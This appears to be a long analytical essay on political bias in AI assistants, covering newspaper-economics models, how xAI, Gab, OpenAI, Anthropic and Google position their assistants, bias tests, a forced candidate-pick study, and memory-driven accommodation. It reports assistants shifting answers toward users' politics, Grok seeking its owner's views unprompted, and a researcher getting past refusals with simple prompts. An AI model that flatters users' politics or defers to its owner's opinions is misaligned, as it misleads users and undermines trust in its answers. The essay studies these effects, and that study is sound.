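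Competition grew as partisanship declined. Between 1870 and 1890, the share of these cities with at least three dailies rose from 31% to 65%, and the independents' share of all dailies tripled. This fits the reputation model better, especially since the telegraph and wire services were making facts cheaper to obtain. It counts against Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, although that model has only two sellers, and a third might attract readers in the middle.

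Gentzkow and colleagues prefer an explanation based on sellers. Politicians paid newspapers with money, printing contracts and government jobs, and some owners had political ambitions of their own. In their model, a newspaper prints a damaging story if the profit from additional readers exceeds the value of the political favors it loses. Suppose a story would cost the owner $1,000 in favors, and each additional reader brings in 2 cents more in advertising than the copy costs to print. A paper that would gain 10,000 readers suppresses the story because printing it would bring in only $200, while a paper that would gain 100,000 readers prints it because it would bring in $2,000. Between 1870 and 1910, the real price of newsprint fell by four-fifths and circulation grew enormously, so newspapers gave up more profit when they suppressed news. Petrova (2009) supports this account with evidence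 that nineteenth-century newspapers were more likely to be independent in places with higher advertising revenue.

Cheap paper can't be the whole explanation, though. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* (Hirano and Snyder, 2024) tracks how much more coverage newspapers gave to their own party's politicians and activities. The difference shrank gradually over the whole century, by nearly as much after 1920 as before. Population and wealth, rough proxies for advertising revenue, explained only a small part of the decline. The spread of radio and television had no clear effect.

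Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory better explains which party a partisan newspaper chooses. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014), in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, studied American dailies in 1924. When a town's Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher, Republican papers' circulation relative to Democratic papers' was 10% higher. NBER's *Competition and Ideological Diversity among Newspapers* (2012) reports that the same 10-point difference made a new paper 23 points more likely to choose the Republican side. But after controlling for the town's politics, each Republican paper already in town made that choice about 15 points less likely. Newspapers evidently wanted to please readers but also to differ from competitors.

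However, the study of 1924 newspapers leaves out papers that had always been independent and assigns those that had dropped a party label to their former party. It therefore shows how newspapers chose between the two parties, but not why so many moved toward the center.

### What is different about assistants

Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers sell only news, but politics is a tiny part of what most people use an assistant for. Suppose politics counts for half a percent of a user's satisfaction, about its share of conversations with Claude. In the worked example, *χ* and *φ* then fall from 1 to 0.005. The two sellers still choose −1.5 and 1.5, but the price their political distance lets them charge falls from 3 to 0.015. A seller that moved from the center to −1.5 would gain less than 0.002 per user in the market. Almost any cost of slanting, such as losing a few business customers,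 would outweigh that gain.

The sellers in the model move apart to avoid a price war, but most people use assistants without paying. If both products are free, users choose the one closer to their views, so each seller gains by moving toward the other until both are in the center. This outcome is less stable with three or more sellers, because one that moves slightly to the side can take nearly everyone on that side. Even then, free assistants should stay closer to their users' views than newspapers that compete on price.

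Businesses and governments often buy the same underlying models that consumers use. A bank that puts an assistant on its website doesn't need it to agree with anyone's politics and may worry about offending customers. In the newspaper model, the bank resembles a reader with a *φ* of 0, who only loses from slant. A government that buys assistants may have political preferences of its own, and a seller that wants the contract would slant toward them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that the cost of a partisan answer may also depend on whether a company operates under Chinese or European Union rules. Neutrality might therefore be the most profitable position in one country and not in another.

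The reputation model applies especially well to assistants, since a user who runs code quickly finds out whether it works. Political claims vary more in how easily users can check them. Users can eventually check whether unemployment rose by looking at official statistics, but they have no comparable way to check whether the death penalty is just. The model therefore predicts little slant in code, somewhat more in forecasts and claims about causes, and the most in answers that users can never check.

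But success at checkable tasks can also give a seller less reason to flatter users instead of answering political questions honestly. The user in the earlier example was 60% sure that crime had risen. If a year of working code has made them 95% sure that the assistant is excellent, agreeing with them about crime instead of contradicting them improves its reputation by only about 1 point, rather than 6. This assumes that users think of reliability as a single quality. Someone who has heard that an assistant's training data is politically biased may trust its code and still distrust its political answers.

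### High development costs and cheap slant

Developing a leading model is expensive, which limits the number of companies that can do it and pushes them to appeal to a broad public. Making an existing model partisan can take as little as a page of standing instructions. Suppose a company keeps $5 a month from each subscriber after paying for computing. It would need nearly 17 million subscribers to recover $1 billion a year in development costs, but only about 33,000 to cover a $2 million budget for adapting someone else's model. These figures are invented, but the difference in cost is the main reason to expect small partisan sellers even if the large ones stay neutral.

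A seller may not be able to produce every slant it wants through instructions alone. *POW* (2025) compared the positions that language models take by default with the range they cover when told to play different roles. Most models were left-leaning and liberal by default, and the range differed strikingly between developers' models. A partisan seller might therefore have to look for a suitable model or pay for further training.

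An owner may also want slant for its own sake, as some nineteenth-century publishers did. In the model of Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, this costs the owner more in a larger market, because the owner gives up profit on more customers. A rich enough owner can still afford to slant the product in a large market.

### A different answer for each user

An assistant can write a different answer for each user, unlike a newspaper, which has to print the same edition for everyone. Mullainathan and Shleifer come closest to this case in a footnote about one company that owns two newspapers. Such a company would give the papers different slants to suit different readers, but it would have no reason to slant either one beyond the views of the most extreme readers, because the two papers wouldn't be competing with each other.

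In the worked example, an owner of two papers does best to place them at −1 and 1, and can charge 5.5 for either, compared with 5 for a single centrist paper. A seller that tailored every answer would slant toward each user's belief. When the data are 0, the user at −1 would hear −0.5 and the user at 1 would hear 0.5, which is what each prefers. Users wouldn't have to switch to a competitor to get the slant they prefer, so tailoring could replace partisan sorting altogether.

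In the reputation model, the same seller has a reason to be cautious, because two users who compare conflicting answers learn that the assistant was wrong at least once, even if they never find out the truth. Tailoring the emphasis of an answer is safer for the seller than tailoring a figure. Some tailoring may be unintended, such as the slight shift that auditors found with ChatGPT's memory.

### Three kinds of market

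Mullainathan and Shleifer's model predicts a politically split market if people pay for assistants, care strongly about politics, and each assistant gives all its users the same answers. There is little sign of such a split so far. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models gave more liberal answers than others, but the differences varied by topic. On criminal justice and economic systems, Grok 4.1 Fast was about as liberal as the most liberal of the other models, or more so. If sellers were using political differences to protect their prices, their models' answers would be less similar.

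A few broad, roughly neutral products are more likely if development costs, free access and business customers matter most. The reputation model also suggests that a company with a politically mixed public will stay roughly neutral, at least on questions where the truth comes out. On other questions, under this model, the company could repeat whatever most of its users already believe.

The remaining possibility, a neutral center with small partisan rivals, seems to best fit what is known about assistants. Most users have little reason to pay for political agreement, but a committed minority does, and serving them costs little. *Competition and Cognition in the Market for Online News* (2025), a theoretical study, finds that neutral outlets may benefit when polarization is uneven and when people perceive them as neutral. A company in the center therefore has to worry about its reputation for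 neutrality as well as its answers.

American news has gone through something similar. From 1949, the federal Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Regulators repealed it in 1987, partly because Americans had so many other sources of news by then. *AI's Political Architecture* describes how cable channels, talk radio and the internet then helped bring back partisan news. Yet the older newspapers did not follow these cheap new outlets in serving partisans. Hirano and Snyder found no increase in the partisanship of newspaper coverage between 1980 and 2018.

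## How AI companies have positioned their assistants politically

The market for assistants already includes a few large products whose makers claim to be neutral and some smaller ones for conservatives. Gab, a right-wing social network, offers an openly conservative assistant called Arya. xAI presents Grok, and Trump's Truth Social presents Truth Search, as a corrective to the bias of other assistants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta describe their products as even-handed and cite their own tests. Google's Gemini often declines to take a political position.

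A company's positioning is a poor guide to how its assistant answers. Arya and Truth Search have both scored left of center in tests, and Grok's score depends heavily on the version, its instructions and the kind of test.

### Assistants sold to conservatives

Gab says it built Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles", according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave Arya and six other chatbots two political quizzes in 2025. The Political Compass Test asks how strongly a person agrees with each of 62 statements and scores the answers on an economic scale and a social one. The Pew Research Center's quiz has 16 questions and a single scale, from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers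 asked each question three times in separate chats and entered the most frequent answer. If a chatbot refused to choose, they repeated the instruction up to five times.

Arya was the most conservative of the seven on both Political Compass scales and landed at the far right of Pew's. On a scale from 0 to 100, it rated Republicans 70 and Democrats 20, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. But its answers varied between attempts on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong". A conservative who switched to Arya would have got the politics Gab advertised but a less reliable product.

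Truth Social put less effort into changing its assistant's politics. Truth Search runs on Perplexity, and Brookings found that Truth Social seemed to have changed little besides the choice of sources. Truth Search cited the same handful of conservative outlets whatever the question, and many of the articles had little to do with what was asked. When asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, it cited one article about public broadcasting alongside others about education and Trump's appearance at the United Nations. Its answers still scored as liberal on both Political Compass scales and as "outsider left" in Pew's typology. Users therefore saw outlets they trusted cited beneath answers that many of them would have disagreed with.

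### How xAI changed Grok

Musk launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. During 2025, xAI repeatedly rewrote Grok's standing instructions, and outsiders could often match changes in the wording to changes in its answers.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes two early cases. In February 2025, an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. X users discovered this when they asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and read its reasoning. xAI removed the instruction and said that Musk had not been involved. In May, someone at the company added an instruction about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok then brought up when asked about baseball, animals and taxes. The South African government has not sponsored any such killings. xAI called the change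 unauthorized and promised to publish Grok's instructions from then on.

xAI authorized the changes to Grok that summer. In June, Grok's output included the claim that violence by right-wing Americans tends to be deadlier, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. The replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unclear which of these, if any, xAI used.

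Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. *The New York Times* measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the instructions xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok said under the mid-May instructions that it couldn't answer without neutral statistics, but under the July 6 instructions it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. At about the same time, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank (Fortune, 2025).

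On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. Both explanations may be right, since several of the posts were replies to people provoking it. xAI temporarily took Grok offline and removed the instruction.

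Before the next model, Grok 4, answered a question about immigration policy, it searched for Musk's views on immigration. It did not search for his views when asked about the best type of mango. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* points out that the model's instructions did not tell it to consult Musk. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. An owner's opinions can evidently influence a model's answers in this way, even without an instruction to consult them. On July 15, xAI added an instruction to answer from "independent analysis".

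According to the *Times* analysis quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), these edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by July 11, particularly those about government and the economy. On about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, the answers had moved to the left. The version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses, which didn't have these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that the instructions accounted for most of the slant in the public version.

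Brookings attributes Grok's shift mainly to further training. It cites an example from July 2025, when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic, and a version released the next day named low birth rates instead. But a rewritten instruction would explain an overnight change at least as well. Training probably matters more for lasting differences between versions, which are harder for outsiders to trace.

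Grok's publicity in 2026 is better documented than the changes to the model. In February, Musk praised the new Grok 4.20 as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" about whether America is on stolen land. Grok had answered no, while some competitors called the question complex, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*. An xAI spokesperson said that the "woke mind virus" had lobotomized every other major model. Miller (2026) reports in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that Musk and other X users spent a week posting comparisons with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. People who already admire Grok chose these examples, so they are weak evidence of how it usually answers. They do show that xAI markets blunt answers as honest and qualified ones as biased, even on questions that depend on values.

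#### Grokipedia

Grok also writes an online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which offers a larger sample of its work than any quiz. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), xAI released it in late 2025, intended partly as an unbiased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares the two encyclopedias' biographies of the same people. It defines an article's lean as the probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives minus the probability that they support liberals, averaged across the article's sentences.

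Across all 98,013 matched biographies, Grokipedia was on average only 0.002 to the right of Wikipedia. But of the 572 biographies of Republican politicians, 89% were further right in Grokipedia. The average score for Republicans was 0.053 in Wikipedia and 0.180 in Grokipedia. Only about half of the biographies of Democrats were further right in Grokipedia.

The study fits a straight line to the shift for politicians. The line puts the shift at 0.067 to the right for a politician whose voting record scores zero, and 0.227 further right for each unit more conservative. Negative scores are liberal, and the shift is zero at about −0.3 and leftward for politicians more liberal than that. Grokipedia favors the right overall, but to some extent its articles also describe politicians as their own side would. The study found no sign of extra help for the candidates Musk paid to elect. Republicans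 in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 got a shift only 0.016 larger than Republicans in comparable races, well within the margin of error.

### Companies that test themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, when the Trump administration was pressing companies about "woke AI". OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic came in five versions, from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one, with a neutral question in the middle. One of OpenAI's own models then scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

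- stating a political opinion as the assistant's own
- covering one side of an issue more fully than the other
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- dismissing the user's point of view
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Their answers were close to objective when the question was neutral and more biased when it was emotionally charged. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If politics made up half a percent of responses, as it does of conversations with Claude in the United States, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

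Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same help from opposite sides. One might ask for an essay arguing that Democrats have the better approach to health care, and the other for the same essay about Republicans. A Claude model compared the two answers in each of 1,350 pairs. It judged whether they were equally detailed, engaged and well supported, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether Claude had refused. In November 2025, Anthropic reported these scores for even-handedness:

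| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are more useful for understanding the test than for choosing an assistant. Grok 4 scored 96%, though Americans had rated Grok's answers the most left-leaning of the major models a few months earlier. The two findings are compatible because an assistant can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean left when answering an open question about the death penalty.

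When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left. It said that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers half as often as its predecessor and about as often as Grok, and that it refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7%. Seven months later, Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's table, 30 points behind Grok. The companies had measured different things, but a customer comparing their claims could not have known which measure mattered more.

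*AI's Political Architecture* calls the OpenAI and Anthropic tests serious and well designed but objects that both companies used their own models as judges. If training has given a model a political lean, the model may fail to detect that lean in the answers it grades. In the research behind the essay, models' ratings of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans. The public is also unlikely to trust a company that grades its own models.

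Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5 and got broadly similar results. Those results, and the fact that two competitors scored higher than Claude, make it less likely that Claude was simply favoring itself. But they don't rule out a bias that the graders share. If both models rate slightly left-leaning answers as neutral, their grades will agree, and a developer who trains an assistant until both rate its answers neutral will end up with a slightly left-leaning assistant.

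Brookings complains that the companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell how they developed the tests or whether a developer could game them. This criticism applies more to OpenAI, which did not provide a way to reproduce its results. Anthropic published its materials, so a critic can run the test with a different judge, such as a panel of people from both parties.

### Declining to take part

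Gemini was the only chatbot in the Brookings study that consistently refused to answer the quiz questions, replying that, as an AI, it had no political beliefs or personal preferences. Google had reason to be careful, because conservatives had attacked Gemini in February 2024 for generating historically inaccurate images of Nazis, the Founding Fathers and nineteenth-century senators. Google may have caused the inaccuracies by overcorrecting for racial bias in training.

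An assistant can also be too cautious. The same month, a user asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm, and it answered that everyone had to decide for themselves. Google quickly fixed that answer, but an assistant that avoids taking sides still has to recognize questions that have only one reasonable side.

Google's models seem to have become more reluctant over time to match voters to parties. *LLMs as voting advice machines* found that Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 25% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 66.7% and Gemini 3 Flash 91.7%. Grok 4.1 Fast declined least often, at 6.7%. Anthropic moved in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the Brookings quizzes, adding context about the debate, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly refused, and when it did pick an option, it sometimes described the choice as arbitrary.

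Refusing doesn't guarantee neutrality. Gemini 3 Flash made few recommendations, but all of them went to Democrats. An assistant can also discuss politics without stating a preference. In June 2026, Gemini readily gave arguments about policy when asked, and usually gave both sides.

### The government as a customer

The federal government buys AI, so it can put pressure on companies without regulating what they sell to the public. In July 2025, Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for those judgments or can readily find out about them. If a vendor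 breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for shutting the system down.

The White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must provide documents describing the model and its acceptable uses, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as bias test results or the model's standing instructions. The guidance does not set a maximum level of bias or require a particular test, so a company can comply largely by disclosing how it built and tested its model, and a test the company wrote may count in its favor.

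There is a reasonable case for the order. Government employees serve people of both parties and shouldn't have to rely on a tool that favors one of them. The Gemini images showed that a developer with good intentions can still produce historically inaccurate results. Members of both parties saw a left slant in most models' answers even when they didn't know who had made the models, so the complaint is not only a conservative one. The order leaves companies free to sell any assistant they like to other customers, and its emphasis on disclosure would make it harder for an owner to secretly add a political instruction.

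The main objection is that the order takes a side while demanding neutrality. Brookings notes that its examples of ideological bias include "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Conservatives object to all of these ideas, and the order has no matching list of ideas that liberals object to. A model that accurately summarized research on unconscious bias could meet the order's demand for truth and still be suspected of violating its demand for neutrality. *AI's Political Architecture* adds that the order did not say how to measure ideological bias or how to keep the policy from becoming censorship. The later guidance did little about measurement, which leaves officials a good deal of discretion.

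The objection is a strong criticism of the order's wording, but there is little sign so far that the order has changed ordinary assistants. Brookings found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become meaningfully more conservative in response to the change of power in Washington, and Musk was already complaining about Grok's politics before Trump signed the order. A left lean also persisted after the guidance took effect.

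### The Washington Post's test

In a June 2026 analysis for *The Washington Post*, Schaul asked six models political questions and counted how many answers contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder reports the results.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | How the company positions its assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | Objective by default |
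| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | No prominent claim in American politics |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | Openly conservative |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | Even-handed |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | "Truth-seeking" and anti-"woke" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | Avoids taking sides |

Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one, although it had been the most conservative chatbot in the Brookings quizzes. Gab may have changed the model after those quizzes, or its training may have taught Arya to pick conservative options from a list but done less to change the arguments it produced in its own words. In either case, Arya's conservative label did not ensure conservative answers.

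Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, so its answers partly reflect its positioning. On trans rights, it gave only right-leaning arguments, which matched Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that someone at the company intervened on that topic. The history of Grok's instructions makes this plausible, but one topic is weak evidence, and Grok 4 had once adopted Musk's views without being instructed to.

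Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory, which it said could strengthen the economy. Many users would not think balance requires that argument. The Decoder also objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so an answer that gives only the left-leaning argument may just be accurate. This objection has little force on the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades and which OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models both argued against.

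The percentages probably overstate the lean that most users see, because ChatGPT's percentage fell by more than half when others repeated the test without Schaul's instructions.

### Forcing models to pick a candidate

Two weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, three times per race. The prompt named the race but not the candidates and continued, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding", according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The models could search the web before answering.

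GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time, excluding refusals and choices of candidates from outside the two main parties. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports the full counts.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 (75%) | 86 (6%) |
| Republican | 29 (2%) | 952 (66%) |
| Someone else | 13 (1%) | 24 (2%) |
| Refused | 313 (22%) | 375 (26%) |

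The models' picks mostly did not reflect local voters' likely preferences. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Parikh found that Grok was more likely to suggest a Democrat when the Republican faced a controversy, such as sexual harassment accusations.

The two models' searches also differed. Grok's search results included posts on X for 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, for 23%. GPT-6.1 Sol relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to look up health care and abortion, whereas Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes searched only for the Democrat.

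Convovo then turned off web search and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. In a sample of 30 races, GPT-6.1 Sol still picked the Democrat in 24, while Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other 3. Of all 479 races, Grok refused on all three tries in 441, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is built into the model and that Grok's comes from its searches.

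The conclusion about GPT is well supported because its lean persisted without search results. The conclusion about Grok is less certain. As 林 points out, the new test both turned off search and supplied the candidates' names, and either change could have made Grok refuse. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't read. Parikh thinks they may be hidden instructions. If so, they could have affected both what Grok searched for and when it refused.

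OpenAI replied that Convovo had tested the interface for software developers, with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that this "doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT. In Convovo's own test, the consumer apps for both models refused to pick a candidate. The Algorithms+Elections Project's findings also support OpenAI. The project had people ask for voting advice in their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the election, and only 2 of 576 answers contained an outright recommendation. Users of products that other companies build on these models, such as a chatbot on a news site, are the most likely to encounter the behavior Convovo found.

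But a refusal may only hide a political preference. Parikh later got around the refusals in both consumer apps with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched the earlier results. The apps probably won't refuse to say which issues matter most in an election, since that isn't a request for a recommendation, and the same preference could affect which issues they mention. Convovo did not measure the size of this effect. Answers to ordinary questions may be far closer to balanced than 97% and 92%.

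### Why tests rank the same assistant differently

Different testers have placed Grok on the left, near the center and far to the right. One of the more favorable results came from Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models. Its *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* had four models rate their agreement with political statements on a seven-point scale. All four came out left of center, with Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral.

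| Source | Version | What Grok had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Grok 4 | Rate agreement with statements | Slightly left of center |
| Brookings, Political Compass | Public version, 2025 | Rate agreement with statements | Clearly further right than in earlier tests |
| Brookings, Pew quiz | Public version, 2025 | Choose between listed answers | "Establishment liberal" |
| *AI’s Political Architecture* | Late summer 2025 | Answer open questions for the public to rate | Most left-leaning of the major models |
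| *LLMs as voting advice machines* | Grok 4.1 Fast | Match voters to parties | 45% Democratic, 48% Republican |
| The Decoder, on the *Post*'s test | Grok 4.3 | Answer policy questions briefly | 40% only left-leaning arguments |
| 林, on Convovo's test | Grok 4.7 | Name one candidate | 92% Republican |

Some of the differences must come from changes to Grok, since the table covers well over a year. But Brookings got conflicting results from the two quizzes it gave the same assistant in the same study, so the choice of test must also affect the results.

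One reason is the choice of topics. After the changes of July 2025, Grok had moved right on economic questions and left on many social ones. Suppose an assistant scores +1 (right) on every economic question and −1 (left) on every social one. Its average score would describe its answers poorly and would depend on the mix of questions. The average would be +0.33 on a quiz with 40 economic and 20 social questions, and −0.33 on a quiz with 20 economic and 40 social questions.

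Averaging can also make an assistant with extreme opinions look moderate. On a scale from −3 to +3, an assistant that answers −3 to half the questions and +3 to the other half averages 0, while one that always answers −1 averages −1. The first would rank as more neutral, though users might find every answer slanted. Promptfoo also found that Grok was the model most likely to take extreme positions, so averaging may have helped its place in Promptfoo's ranking.

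A forced choice, by contrast, makes a small preference look large. If a model rates the Democrat 51 and the opponent 49 in every race, and always names the higher-rated candidate, it will pick Democrats 100% of the time. Asked an open question, the same model might describe both candidates almost equally favorably. Convovo's percentages therefore show how consistently each model favored a party, but not how strongly.

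Open questions come closest to ordinary use. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall wanted to rate answers like those typical users see, and they added to the study some of the other questions respondents said they would ask the models. Open answers can include evidence, qualifications and the other side's arguments, which a quiz leaves out. This kind of test is the most relevant for predicting whether users will leave an assistant because of its politics. A quiz or forced choice is more useful for finding a preference that an assistant doesn't normally express.

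What the model knows about the voter also matters. When *LLMs as voting advice machines* asked models to match voters to parties, GPT-5.2 recommended Democrats and Republicans 16.7% of the time each and declined the rest of the time. Convovo told the models nothing about the voter, so they could rely only on their own leanings and their search results. An assistant that remembers a year of someone's conversations has much more information about that person.

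## Different answers for different users of one assistant

A liberal and a conservative who ask ChatGPT the same question about the death penalty may get different answers, because ChatGPT may have information about each of them. If the answers shift toward each user's politics, this is accommodation. The best evidence suggests that ChatGPT accommodates users only slightly in real accounts. Experiments with scripted users have found much larger shifts, and their size varies a lot between assistants.

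### What counts as accommodation

Many personalized answers don't depend on the user's politics. When voters ask who is running for the Senate, an assistant should give different names in Ohio and Texas, but the same names to a Democrat and a Republican in the same state.

A loaded question can also produce a one-sided answer without the assistant accommodating the user's politics. Someone who asks for the best arguments against the death penalty should get arguments against it. If a conservative would get the same answer to the same question, the assistant is responding to the question rather than to the person.

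Accommodation is one form of what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear. An assistant that praises everybody's business plan is sycophantic but not politically accommodating. Both behaviors probably come from training on people's judgments, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

To isolate accommodation, a researcher has to keep the question the same and change only what the assistant knows about the user's politics.

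### How an assistant learns a user's politics

Some users tell the assistant which party they support. They can do this in a conversation or in ChatGPT's custom instructions, a setting that applies to every conversation.

Other users reveal their politics through their opinions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, by the political scientist Joan Timoneda, tested six AI systems with scripted users who discussed abortion without naming a party. When these users then asked the systems to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal, all six put them in the right order. A party label and a stated opinion may also have separate effects. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests this by giving models the label, the opinion, both or neither, and Timoneda reports that the label and the opinion shift answers through different channels.

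Even a user's job could give an assistant a clue to their politics. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of AI agents, includes a test in which the agent's memory contains only the user's job, either college professor or real estate broker. Professors are among the most Democratic occupational groups in the United States, and real estate brokers are among the most Republican. For comparison, another version of the memory notes that the user keeps a houseplant.

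Saved memory carries such information from one conversation to the next, but what ChatGPT saves is hard to predict. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tried to give new accounts a political history by repeating statements such as "I believe abortion should be legal" up to ten times, but ChatGPT saved none of them. It saved a view on abortion only after eight messages of discussion, then saved the same user's support for gun control at the first mention. Once political views were saved, ChatGPT's answers to other questions mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for the conservative user and "democracy" and "global" more often for the liberal one. Custom instructions had similar effects. The study used only three accounts and an older model, so it shows that saved political views can affect answers, but not how often they do.

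Many users have such memories. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined records donated by more than 1,200 ChatGPT users and found that 766 of them had a total of 12,112 saved memories, or about 16 each. Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete the memories ChatGPT formed from it.

### A test in real accounts

The Algorithms+Elections Project measured how ChatGPT's memory affected its answers to 160 users in the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections. The users lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question through the participant's own account twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, voting advice and local election news.

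The researchers had to ask twice under each setting because ChatGPT's wording usually varies from one answer to the next. They could then subtract this ordinary variation from the difference between answers with and without memory. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of the answers without being shown which ones had used memory, on a scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans).

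With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. That is about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale, using the project's conversion of 0.12 standard deviations to roughly 0.1 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random answer with memory on would be friendlier to the user's party than a random answer with it off about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. Few users would notice this difference, even if they saw both answers.

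ChatGPT told users outright how to vote in only two of the 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, since their tone and sources barely changed. Memory affected slant most on questions about the news.

Some answers changed much more than the average. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 to −3, and with memory the assistant recommended the Democratic candidate. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, but they show that the effect on some users can be large even when the average is small. If memory moved one participant in ten by one standard deviation and did nothing to the rest, the average change would still be 0.10 standard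 deviations.

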